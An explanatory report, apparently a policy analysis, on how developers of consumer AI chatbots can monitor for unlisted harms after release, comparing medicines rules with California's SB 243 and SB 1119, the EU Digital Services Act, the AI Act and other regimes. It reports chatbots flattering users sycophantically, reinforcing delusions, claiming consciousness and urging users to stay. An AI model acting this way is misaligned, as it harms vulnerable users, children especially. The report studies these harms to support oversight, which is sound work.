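# Risk-monitoring plans for consumer AI chatbots: finding and reducing harms nobody listed in advance

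## What a risk-monitoring plan is and what counts as an unknown harm

A risk-monitoring plan is a document in which the developer of an AI chatbot explains how it will look for harm once the public is using the product. It covers what the developer monitors and how, who decides what a finding means, and which findings require the developer to change or withdraw the chatbot. The developer revises the plan for as long as the chatbot is available.

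Makers of medicines and medical devices already use plans like this. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the European Union must submit a risk management plan with its application and keep it up to date throughout the medicine's life, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Risk management plans*. In Great Britain, the maker of a medical device must have a plan for monitoring it after sale and must report serious incidents to the regulator, according to the UK government's *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025). Software counts as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, so a general chatbot is normally not covered by either set of rules, and its developer's duties come from other laws.

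A hypothetical general chatbot has 5 million weekly users, a tenth of them under 18, and handles 20 million conversations a week. A fault that occurs in one conversation in a million would occur about twenty times a week.

### How a chatbot reaches its users

A chatbot has several parts. Its base is a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a conversation. The developer begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on tone, topics and limits that users rarely see. Many products add a memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones. Filters check the user's message, the reply or both, and can block a reply or replace it with a crisis-line number.

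When a 15-year-old types a question into the invented chatbot, the model receives the system prompt, anything stored in memory about her, the conversation so far and the question. It generates a reply, which a filter then allows or blocks. The same question a week later may get a different reply, partly because the model's replies are partly random and partly because the developer may have updated any of these parts, often without announcing it.

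Outside researchers can often test only the underlying model. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots through companies' programming interfaces (APIs), and they note that their results therefore don't account for system prompts, safety filters or memory.

### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

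In their study, one of the more careful tests of its kind, three psychiatrist co-authors designed 30 simulated users by combining each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six things a person might want from the conversation, such as agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky. A language model played each user, and another model scored the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Across 810 conversations, the scores rose as the conversations went on, fastest for the simulated users with mania or psychosis. The same chatbots received lower scores when the simulated users were in good mental health. A tester who asks only single questions, or considers only an average user, can therefore miss concerning replies that appear later in a conversation or with more vulnerable users.

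Newer models mostly did better, which supports testing. But the best scorer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged a near-perfect 1.02 when one company's models played the user and the judge and 1.90 when another company's did, so the score partly depends on whose models play those roles. The conversations also lasted at most ten turns. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that in the suicides reported in the news between 2024 and 2026, people had often confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages.

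Testing for longer and with more people before release would help, but some effects take weeks or months to build up, and a trial with enough people over enough months to detect them would effectively be a release. Updates would probably have replaced the tested version by the time the trial ended. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, call testing before release "finite by design", since no tester can anticipate everything a system will do once it meets a real and changing population. Even if a test finds no failures, rare ones may still occur after release.

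### The classification used for medicines

Medicines regulators have long faced this problem, and their terms are useful here. The European Medicines Agency defines an identified risk as an unwelcome event with adequate evidence linking it to the medicine. A potential risk is one where there is some basis for suspecting a link, but nobody has confirmed it. Either kind is "important" if it could change the balance of risk and benefit or has implications for public health. Missing information is a gap in knowledge about safety, or about use in particular groups of patients, that could be clinically significant.

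The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) is based on the premise that some risks come to light only after a medicine is on sale. It asks companies to plan for finding new reactions as well as studying known ones. The list of risks is meant to change. Evidence may confirm a suspected risk, which then becomes an identified risk, or fail to support it, in which case the company can remove it from the list.

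Much of this also applies to chatbots. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, cites researchers who found that some of Microsoft Copilot's answers to medication questions were inaccurate and could do serious harm. The European agency treats an event as a potential risk if it is known from other substances in the same class. By that reasoning, harm from a wrong dose belongs on the invented chatbot's list as a potential risk from the first day. It becomes an identified risk once users report such harm and the transcripts support their reports.

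In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) describe psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that begin or worsen during intensive chatbot use. They state explicitly that nobody has established the cause, and the evidence so far consists of media reports, individual case reports and early observational data. Psychosis is therefore a potential risk, and surely an important one. The developer might list the effect of a year's daily use under missing information.

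The fit gets worse because a chatbot can change after release. A drug tablet sold in March has the same contents as one sold in September, but the invented chatbot's developer can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon without telling anyone. Evidence about a chatbot therefore applies to a particular version, and an identified risk may disappear with one update and come back with the next.

Overdose is also hard to define for a chatbot. The European Medicines Agency defines it as a quantity above the maximum in the product information, but chatbots have no such maximum. There is therefore no set limit for judging whether six hours a night is too much, and it isn't obvious whether to count messages, hours or consecutive days. "Off-label" use, meaning medical use outside the terms of the authorisation, has no counterpart either. As *Technological folie à deux* observes, the boundaries between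 using a chatbot for work, support and companionship are blurry, and one person may drift across them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue that risk managers for general-purpose systems have to look beyond intended uses, and they judge the methods for anticipating misuse to be immature.

All this enlarges the missing-information class. For a drug with a defined set of patients, the gaps make a manageable list, but for a chatbot nearly every combination of user, purpose and length of use is a gap. Under the medicines guideline, a company can't list a group just because it lacks data about it; it also needs a scientific reason to think that safety might differ there. Thin training data in Sindhi would qualify as a reason, but left-handedness would not. However, this rule also excludes the gaps that nobody yet has grounds to worry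 about, and any of them could contain a new kind of harm.

### Five things people mean by "unknown"

Strictly defined, an unknown harm is a harm, or a pattern of harm in a particular group or kind of use, that is not on the developer's list at release. But people use the term for at least five different situations, and a method that works for one can be useless for another.

The grief people feel when their AI companion is discontinued is a good example of a new kind of harm. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, found that an expert taxonomy from MIT lacked this harm and others. They had a language model pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million on the forum site Reddit, then built categories from the posts themselves, without a preset list. Only open-ended reading of posts, complaints or conversations can find such a harm, because a classifier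 (a program that labels conversations for a given feature) can only label a feature that someone has already named. Open-ended reading can also miss harms, since some topics in the Reddit data were too rare to get a category, and Reddit's users are younger, more male and more American than the general public.

A harm that is already on the list is not, strictly, an unknown harm, even if nobody knows how often it happens. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives the example of conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, where the unknown is how many times per year the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. Au Yeung and colleagues report OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that share held for the invented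 chatbot, it would mean 7,500 people a week. But the estimate counts users in distress, not how often the chatbot answered them badly. Random sampling and a classifier of known accuracy can supply that number.

A known harm can also go unnoticed in a group that nobody has examined. *CENTRY* points out that a chatbot sold as multilingual may do poorly in Bodo or Sindhi if its training and testing included little of either language. Suppose the invented chatbot handles a message about self-harm well in English but clumsily in Sindhi, and that one conversation in a thousand is in Sindhi. A random sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about five in Sindhi, too few to noticeably change the average. The developer has to break its measurements down by language and age, and oversample the small groups.

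Other harms appear only over many conversations. A user might talk to the chatbot every night for two months and gradually stop ringing her sister, though no single conversation looks alarming. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that by the time a user meets a crisis safeguard, the system may already have deepened reliance or displaced other support. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental-health harm, 95 of them first-hand, which often involved intensive use. Because people chose to come forward, the accounts can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. To see the harm emerge, a developer would have to follow the same users over weeks and ask them how they are doing.

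Finally, an update can create a harm that last month's product did not cause, as when a 2025 update made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic, that is, inclined to flatter and agree at the user's expense. Measurements that lump all versions together will blur the change. What helps is to tag every conversation with the version that produced it, to compare the new version with the old one on similar users, and to watch complaints closely in the days after release. Rowe and colleagues found spikes in Reddit posts that followed particular releases and updates. (The categories overlap: grief over a discontinued companion is a new kind of harm and also the result of a change to the product.)

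### Harm to a person and risky behaviour by the chatbot

A harm is something bad that happens to a person, such as losing sleep, money, a friendship or touch with reality. Risky behaviour is something the chatbot does that could plausibly lead to harm, such as telling a lonely user that it understands him better than his friends do. Most monitoring covers only the behaviour, because the developer's records consist of messages. If a user stops writing, the log doesn't show whether he got bored, recovered or went into hospital.

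Akpinar and colleagues build their method on this point. They define eight behaviours to look for in a chatbot's replies, including claims to be conscious, appeals to the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, and promises of unconditional agreement. A lightweight classifier screens every reply, and a language model checks the suspicious ones. Judged against a human annotator's labels, 86% of the system's flags were correct and it caught 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. In 705 conversations from a study of delusion-linked chats, flags came in clusters. For seven of the eight behaviours, the reply after a flagged one showed the same behaviour 3.6 to 7.3 times as often as usual; the eighth had too few flags to judge. A run of flags is therefore more informative than a single flag, which the researchers say is not evidence of harm. Separate studies that follow people over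 time are needed to learn which runs predict that a user will actually come to harm.

Flagged replies don't always cause harm, and harm can occur without them. A user may laugh off an affectionate line that any classifier would flag. Another may grieve for a discontinued companion chatbot that never gave a bad reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the highest risk where replies that would support most people reinforced a particular user's illness. A filter that examines replies one by one may pass them all. If flagged replies fall by half, the chatbot's behavior has changed, but developers need surveys, health evidence and trials that measure how users fare to learn whether fewer people are getting hurt.

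### Planning for what nobody has listed

A risk-monitoring plan cannot list harms that nobody has thought of, but a developer can commit in writing to how it will look for them, what it will do when it finds one, and by when. British device makers already follow a rule of this kind. They must report significant increases in incidents that would not individually need a report, so a problem can trigger a report without anyone having named it beforehand.

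For the invented chatbot, the developer might commit to having reviewers read 500 random conversations a week without a checklist. If they found a pattern that didn't match anything in the risk register, the developer's list of identified and potential risks, the developer would assign it an owner within two working days and make a written decision within fourteen. If the pattern involved death or serious injury, the developer would return to the previous version while it investigated, provided that version was safer.

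The sceptic is partly right. Five hundred conversations out of 20 million is one in 40,000, so the reviewers will miss most rare patterns, and they can't detect that a person has withdrawn from her friends if she never mentions it. The deadlines start only when somebody notices something, so the developer should also record searches that found nothing, including the number of conversations read and the languages and age groups covered, because "we found nothing" means very little without those figures.

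## Work out which legal duties apply

Before the developer of the invented chatbot can write its plan, it has to find out what the law already requires. No single law sets out all of its duties, and developers of nearly identical products can have quite different ones. The duties depend on where the users live, whether the developer lets children in, whether the chatbot can serve as a companion, how many people in the European Union use it, and whether the developer trained the underlying model or rents one from another company.

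Many of these laws depend on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, meaning that a careful developer should have anticipated it, whether or not the actual developer did. A company that never considered that its chatbot might give a parent the wrong dose of a painkiller could not use that as a defense, because a careful company would have considered it. What counts as foreseeable also changes as knowledge grows. Ten years ago few people would have predicted the grief over discontinued AI companions that Rowe and colleagues documented, but a developer that shuts one down next year will struggle to argue that such grief was unforeseeable.

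A harm that a developer carelessly left off its list can therefore still be foreseeable in law. The law is worst at handling the smaller group of harms that no careful developer would have anticipated.

### California's two chatbot laws

The older law, SB 243, was enacted on 13 October 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), and its main duties began in January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to users in California. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators, SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with adaptive, human-like responses that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Customer-service bots, video-game characters and a few other products are exempt. Because the definition depends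 on what a chatbot can do and not on how the company advertises it, the trade group TechNet complained that it covers general-purpose assistants. The invented chatbot remembers its users and will talk to them about anything, so its developer should assume the definition fits.

SB 243 requires the developer to maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the developer must publish the protocol's details. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the developer must tell users that it is not human. From 1 July 2027, the developer must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The protocol protects adults as well as children, but it covers only suicide and self-harm, and the law does not require the developer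 to look for other harms.

The newer law, SB 1119, is much broader, though only for children. The legislators who wrote it named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* says he died "after coaching by ChatGPT". SB 1119 became law on 10 September 2026 and replaces SB 243's provisions on minors. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, differs in important ways from the drafts that many summaries describe.

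Most of its duties apply only to operators that allow children to use the chatbot. An operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that bars under-18s must publish how it does so, and is then exempt from the risk assessment. The invented chatbot has half a million weekly users under 18, so as long as some of them live in California, its developer can't avoid the assessment unless it bars them all.

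From 1 July 2027, the developer must carry out and document a risk assessment before it releases a new or "substantially modified" chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm" and describe the methods. If the developer used only public benchmarks, it must justify doing no other tests. The developer must also describe any child-safety experts it consulted when developing new evaluation methods.

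A covered harm is one of four kinds of harm that a child's use of the chatbot causes:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child";
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that the law protects;
- unlawful discrimination.

A "child safety risk" is a reasonably foreseeable risk of a covered harm to a child, and the developer must take reasonable measures against each one its assessment identifies. Because foreseeability is part of this definition, it applies to all four covered harms, even though the definitions of the privacy and discrimination harms don't mention it.

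Courts haven't yet had to interpret the phrase "a reasonable child", and it may matter a good deal. A reply that most 15-year-olds would shrug off could badly hurt one who is becoming psychotic, and a court might decide that her injury falls outside the definition. A developer that cares about such children should put the risk on its list either way.

The law is weakest on what happens after release. The June 2026 draft would have required a yearly assessment that took account of "empirical data from actual use", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. The final text contains neither requirement. A new assessment is due only when the developer makes a substantial modification, which the law defines as an update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. Suppose the invented chatbot stays the same for a year while its teenage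 users go from asking about homework to confiding in it every night. Their risk has changed, but the developer owes no new assessment. But a quick rewrite of the system prompt could count as a substantial modification if it made the chatbot markedly more flattering.

Some duties are ongoing. The developer must offer a public channel for third parties, such as parents or teachers, to report incidents regarding a child safety risk. The state's attorney general must open a separate channel for complaints by 1 January 2028. The law doesn't specify what the developer must do with the reports it receives, and the final text drops the June draft's proposal to let third parties read one another's reports. If the developer knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least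 three years.

Read literally, the reporting channel covers only foreseeable risks, because the definition of a child safety risk includes foreseeability. But worried parents won't check the definition before they report, so the developer will also receive reports of strange new harms. After the first few, it can no longer plausibly claim that it couldn't have anticipated the next one.

SB 1119 also lists fourteen behaviours towards children that the developer must take reasonable measures to prevent. They include claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattering out of proportion to the context. Several resemble the behaviours that Akpinar and colleagues trained their classifier to find. The law doesn't explicitly require the developer to count how often these behaviours occur, but a developer would probably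 struggle to show that its measures were reasonable without knowing whether they worked. All fourteen therefore belong in the risk register from the first day.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines, puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, placed ChatGPT in that group as a "very large online search engine". OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The invented chatbot, with 5 million weekly users worldwide, is far below the threshold, but its developer can still learn from these duties, which are probably the widest that any general chatbot now faces.

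Article 34, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires a provider to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of its service. These risks include the spread of illegal content and any "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on interests such as fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The provider must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. It must then take measures against the risks and submit to independent audits.

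Two details of the law are useful for finding unlisted harms. First, the provider has to consider regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state, so the assessment should cover weaker replies in a small language such as Maltese. Second, the duty covers "actual" effects as well as foreseeable ones. If ChatGPT is already damaging people's mental health in a way nobody predicted, OpenAI has a duty to identify that damage diligently.

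How far that duty goes depends on the meaning of "systemic", which the Act explains with examples but doesn't define. A fault that injures one user in a million might not qualify. The DSA Observatory's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* summarises a discussion in which one proposal was to tie the assessments to defined benchmarks, which would make compliance easier to check. Many participants preferred a broad and fairly open reading. The open reading is surely better for unlisted harms, since nobody can write a benchmark for a harm that hasn't been identified yet.

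It's also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. The 159.1 million people are users of its search function, and most conversations don't involve a web search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess too, but they leave the question open. If the Commission decided that the duty covers only search, the assessment could miss the long private conversations in which people become reliant or deluded, which would make it much less useful for protecting mental health.

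The duties under the Act, according to its text in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider. Counting from 31 August, that is 31 December. PPC Land also gives the end of December. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) gives the end of November, which appears to be a miscount. Vermeulen and Lemoine give January 2027, which differs by a day or so at most if the Commission notified OpenAI promptly.

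Regulators enforce the duty to assess. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for failing to assess the systemic risks of illegal products, PPC Land reports, about two years after designating it. A chatbot could be harder to assess. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that generative AI services change quickly through model updates and new features, and that providers have little guidance on how to assess them. If a product changes every few weeks, a yearly assessment will mostly describe versions that are no longer in use.

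### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the closest legal counterpart to a risk-monitoring plan, but that requirement probably doesn't apply to the invented chatbot. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires a provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, and to base this work on a written plan. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this is partly because monitoring helps providers to deal with risks from systems that keep learning, and to take corrective action in time.

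The duty applies only to providers of "high-risk" systems. In draft guidelines, the European Commission divides these into systems that are regulated products or safety components of them, and systems for uses on a list, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. A general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because somebody might ask it for advice about an exam. If the invented developer sold schools a version for marking exams, that version would normally be high-risk and need a plan.

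Article 9, which sets out how providers of these systems must manage risk, separates risks that a provider can anticipate from those that only monitoring reveals. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must:

1. identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
2. estimate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse;
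3. evaluate "other risks possibly arising", using the data from its monitoring after release;
4. adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

The third step has no foreseeability test, which makes it the clearest provision on unlisted harm in any of the binding laws discussed here. A provider probably has to act on a surprising harm as well as evaluate it, although it could argue otherwise because the fourth step refers only to the first. A later paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks it has identified and evaluated under all of these steps. A harm that monitoring has revealed is also a known risk the next time the provider goes through the cycle. However, the Article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

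The European Union's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems starts on the same dates.

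The amendment also made the rules for the monitoring plan less prescriptive. The original Article 72, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* page, required the Commission to adopt a binding act with a template for the plan and a list of its contents by 2 February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a template. Providers of systems for the listed uses could have as little as three months between seeing the template and having to comply.

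One part of the amendment already applies to ordinary chatbots. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that aren't meant for this if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the amendment's introduction, those safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report. If the invented chatbot can make images, its developer therefore needs a way to receive and act on reports, including reports of ways to produce such material that it hadn't anticipated.

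The AI Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers of the most capable models can comply. Developers who follow it assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also use a structured process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to public health, and keep gathering information after release. Of all the texts discussed here, the code comes closest to requesting a search for unlisted harms, but it concerns damage on a very large scale and is addressed to the model's developer. If the invented chatbot runs on a rented model, the search is the job of the company that developed the model, which may never see the chatbot's conversations.

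### Product safety law

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 to consumer products that no more specific safety law covers. A manufacturer must analyse a product's risks before selling it. Once the product is on sale, the manufacturer must give consumers a way to complain, investigate safety complaints and keep a register of them, and report accidents the product causes. Safety is judged under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, and the regulation's introduction mentions risks to mental health from digitally connected products, especially for children.

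These duties would suit a chatbot well. A developer can investigate complaints that nobody predicted, so a register of complaints can reveal an unforeseen harm. The regulation may not apply, however, because it defines a product as an "item" and lawyers disagree about whether software without a physical object is one. A chatbot inside a talking toy is an easier case. The invented developer would be wise to keep the register anyway, since it takes little work and the plan needs one.

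### Rules and requests elsewhere

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, covers chatbots that offer something like therapy or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. A general assistant normally falls outside the law unless its developer promotes it for mental health. The law gives suppliers a legal defence against some claims if they have filed a written policy with the state and follow it. The policy must identify reasonably foreseeable harmful outcomes, give users a way to report harmful interactions, and provide for testing before release and regularly afterwards. The defence therefore rewards suppliers for continuing to test after release, but again they have to identify only the harms they could reasonably foresee.

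In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent a letter to several large AI developers. The letter has no legal force of its own, but in it they ask for more work after release than the statutes do. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorneys general want companies to log incidents publicly, categorise complaints about sycophancy and publish summary figures. They also want companies to publish response timelines (for example, 24 hours for high-risk outputs), notify users who have encountered potentially harmful outputs, and keep decisions about model safety separate from decisions about revenue. Nearly all of these requests concern "sycophantic and delusional outputs", which the letter names in advance. A summary of complaints could still reveal other harms if the developer keeps a category for complaints that don't fit elsewhere.

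Australia's online safety codes have applied to AI companion chatbots since March 2026. They are mainly about keeping sexual, violent and self-harm material away from children, so they too start from a list of known harms. Draft rules on human-like AI, published by China's regulator in December 2025, would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, intervene in extreme cases, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. Dependence is also a named harm, but a provider that followed users over time to detect it might notice slow harms that nobody has listed. The provider would also be continually judging its users' states of mind, which many people would regard as a harm in itself. A UK consultation dated 8 December 2026 creates no duties yet.

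### Whether any law requires a search for unlisted harm

The table compares the main regimes.

| Law | Who has the duty | What they must assess | Duties after release | Beyond foreseeable harm? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No general assessment; a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Maintain the protocol; report yearly to the state | No | January 2026; yearly reports from July 2027 |
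| California SB 1119 | The same operators, if they admit under-18s | Covered harms to children | Reporting channel; crisis response; new assessment at each substantial modification | No | 1 July 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Services with 45 million monthly EU users | Systemic risks | New assessment every year and before critical new features | Partly: "actual" effects count | End of December 2026 for ChatGPT |
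| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Known and foreseeable risks | Continuous monitoring under a written plan | Partly: "other risks" that monitoring reveals | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | Four named risks and any other systemic risks they identify | Continued gathering of information | Yes, for large-scale harm | Model rules since August 2025 |
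| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Makers of consumer products; software is disputed | Risks in normal and foreseeable use | Investigate complaints; report accidents | Only through complaints and accidents | December 2024 |

Most of these laws deal with harms that have already been named or should have been anticipated, and few require a developer to look for others. The strongest exception among the binding laws is the Digital Services Act, because a provider can't diligently identify actual effects by checking only for the harms on its own list. But a provider that commissioned a few expert reports could claim to have been diligent, and the Act doesn't require it to read conversations or follow users over time. Article 9 of the AI Act is more explicit about unexpected risks but applies to almost no consumer chatbots.

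These exceptions require very little of the invented developer. In California, it must maintain a suicide protocol now and, from July 2027, assess foreseeable harm to children at each substantial update. In the EU, it must guard against the banned images and perhaps investigate complaints. Adults make up nine-tenths of its users, and hardly any legal duty requires it to look for harms to them other than suicide and self-harm. Its commitment to have reviewers read 500 random conversations a week would go beyond all of these duties.

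A company can't take precautions against a harm that no careful person would have anticipated, so punishing it for failing to do so would be unfair. This is a good reason to limit liability to foreseeable harms, but a much weaker reason to limit the duty to search for harms, because anyone can foresee that a product with millions of users will cause some harm that isn't on the list. Medicines regulators have acted on that premise for years.

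### The objections of cost, overlap and overreach

Industry groups opposed several parts of SB 1119, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded their arguments against the June draft. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called yearly assessments of each product overly prescriptive and audits burdensome. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that these costs would be hardest on small companies.

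The final law addresses much of this. It requires no yearly assessment, lets developers assess comparable chatbots together, and exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from the audits until 2032. But the change may not save developers work. A developer that makes a substantial update every month now needs twelve assessments a year, where the draft might have required one, and so has a motive to describe its updates as minor. The final law also drops the draft's requirement to consider data from actual use, which was the part most likely to reveal an unlisted harm.

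European legislators accepted a version of the cost argument too. The European Union said it delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. That seems a fair reason to postpone detailed requirements, but it has little bearing on general chatbots, because those requirements were never going to cover most of them.

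TechNet objected that California was adding a second law before anyone could tell whether the first, SB 243, worked, and that developers might need two crisis protocols for the same conversation. Legislators partly addressed this by deleting SB 243's separate rules for minors and by accepting an assessment made under another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar. The EU has a comparable arrangement for AI systems that are also very large search engines, where the assessment under the Digital Services Act comes first. TechNet was right that SB 243 had no track record, but the yearly reports under that law concern suicide and self-harm, so legislators would have learned nothing about emotional reliance or flattery by waiting for them.

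The complaint of overreach is stronger. SB 1119 limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change the limits. TechNet gave the example of a 17-year-old using a general assistant for school work. If her parents never link an account to hers, she is limited to two hours a day, however harmless her questions are. Supporters reply that strict defaults protect the many children whose parents can't keep up with every new control. Both points are true, and which matters more depends on how many teenagers have a parent who will link an account. A developer could measure and publish that number.

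Opponents also argued that the draft's ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was too vague to obey and might violate the constitutional right to free speech. The final text refers to excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is clearer but still leaves a lot to judgement. The committee's staff pointed to a Florida case over the death of a 14-year-old, in which a judge rejected the chatbot company Character.AI's free-speech defence. The parties later settled, so the case produced no authoritative ruling.

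The Chamber of Commerce's coalition warned that forcing companies to disclose internal analyses could discourage candour and invite lawsuits. This objection received less attention, but it matters most for unlisted harms. Suppose one of the invented chatbot's reviewers writes, "Several users seem to have stopped seeing their friends." If a user later sues, that note helps to prove that the harm was foreseeable. A lawyer might therefore advise the developer not to have anyone read the conversations at all.

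SB 1119 resolves the part about disclosure, since the developer has to publish only a high-level child safety policy and not the assessment itself. The foreseeability test partly resolves the rest, because a developer remains responsible for what a careful company would have anticipated, whether or not it looked. But the test doesn't cover patterns that show up only in the developer's own records. Nobody outside could have anticipated them, and a developer that never looks can truthfully plead that it didn't know. Legislators could remove this advantage of not looking by requiring developers to search, or by giving some protection to companies that search in good faith and act on what they find. Utah's defence for suppliers that keep testing is a small step towards the second option, though it applies only to chatbots that resemble therapy.

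## Write the plan before release

Almost no law specifies what the invented developer's plan must contain, so the developer has to borrow a structure and choose most of the numbers itself. It should do this before release, because people who pick a limit after seeing the result tend to pick one that the result doesn't cross. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that by doing this work early, a developer avoids commercial pressure to compromise on safety to meet a release date.

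A developer can test each line of the plan by asking whether an outsider could tell, a year later, if the developer had followed it. A line that gives a measure, a sample size, a limit and a deadline passes this test, but "We monitor continuously" fails because almost nothing would count as breaking it.

### Four models to borrow from

The most complete model is Britain's rules for medical devices. Under *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*, which took effect on 16 June 2025, a manufacturer's plan must include processes for collecting incidents, side effects, complaints and users' experience. It must also include threshold values and the statistical method for recognising a significant increase in incidents. A manufacturer that has committed to a method in advance will find it harder to explain away an increase later. If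 the government asks for the plan, the manufacturer must provide it within three working days.

Some of this fits a chatbot badly. Part of the legal definition of an incident assumes that people use the device according to its instructions, and a general chatbot has few or none. Another part covers any side effect that damages someone's health, and that would carry over well. The reporting schedule is also too slow, because a chatbot may go through dozens of updates between reports. Manufacturers must update their safety reports every one, two or three years, depending on the type of device, according to *Requirements of the manufacturer's PMS system*, guidance on post-market surveillance (PMS) from the MHRA, the UK regulator.

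The AI Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to write a monitoring plan, and the plan's required contents are still mostly undefined. The plan is part of a system's technical documentation, according to the final text of the amendment from the Council of the European Union (2026), but the official template is still to come. Its purpose is also narrower. Under Article 72, the data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a chatbot could pass that evaluation while making its teenage users lonelier.

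In 2024, NIST, the US standards institute, published a profile for generative AI that lists voluntary actions for developers. It directly addresses "previously unknown" risks, and suggests that developers keep procedures for detecting and responding to unanticipated uses, record near-misses, and set criteria for switching a system off. However, its monitoring suggestions don't include numerical limits or deadlines. The main suggestion on monitoring procedures singles out false statements, weapons information and cyberattacks, but not a user's growing dependence on the chatbot.

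Campos and colleagues tie each measure of risk to a measure of how well the safeguards work, a calculation that NIST leaves out. They had catastrophes in mind, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, so their method needs some adapting to cover a chatbot's harm to a lonely teenager.

No one has settled which structure suits chatbots. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and gathered views from about 200 outside experts and from staff at more than ten US federal agencies. They found no trusted standards for monitoring AI after release. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Developers can therefore be excused for choosing imperfect numbers, but they should still choose some.

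### The product and the people who use it

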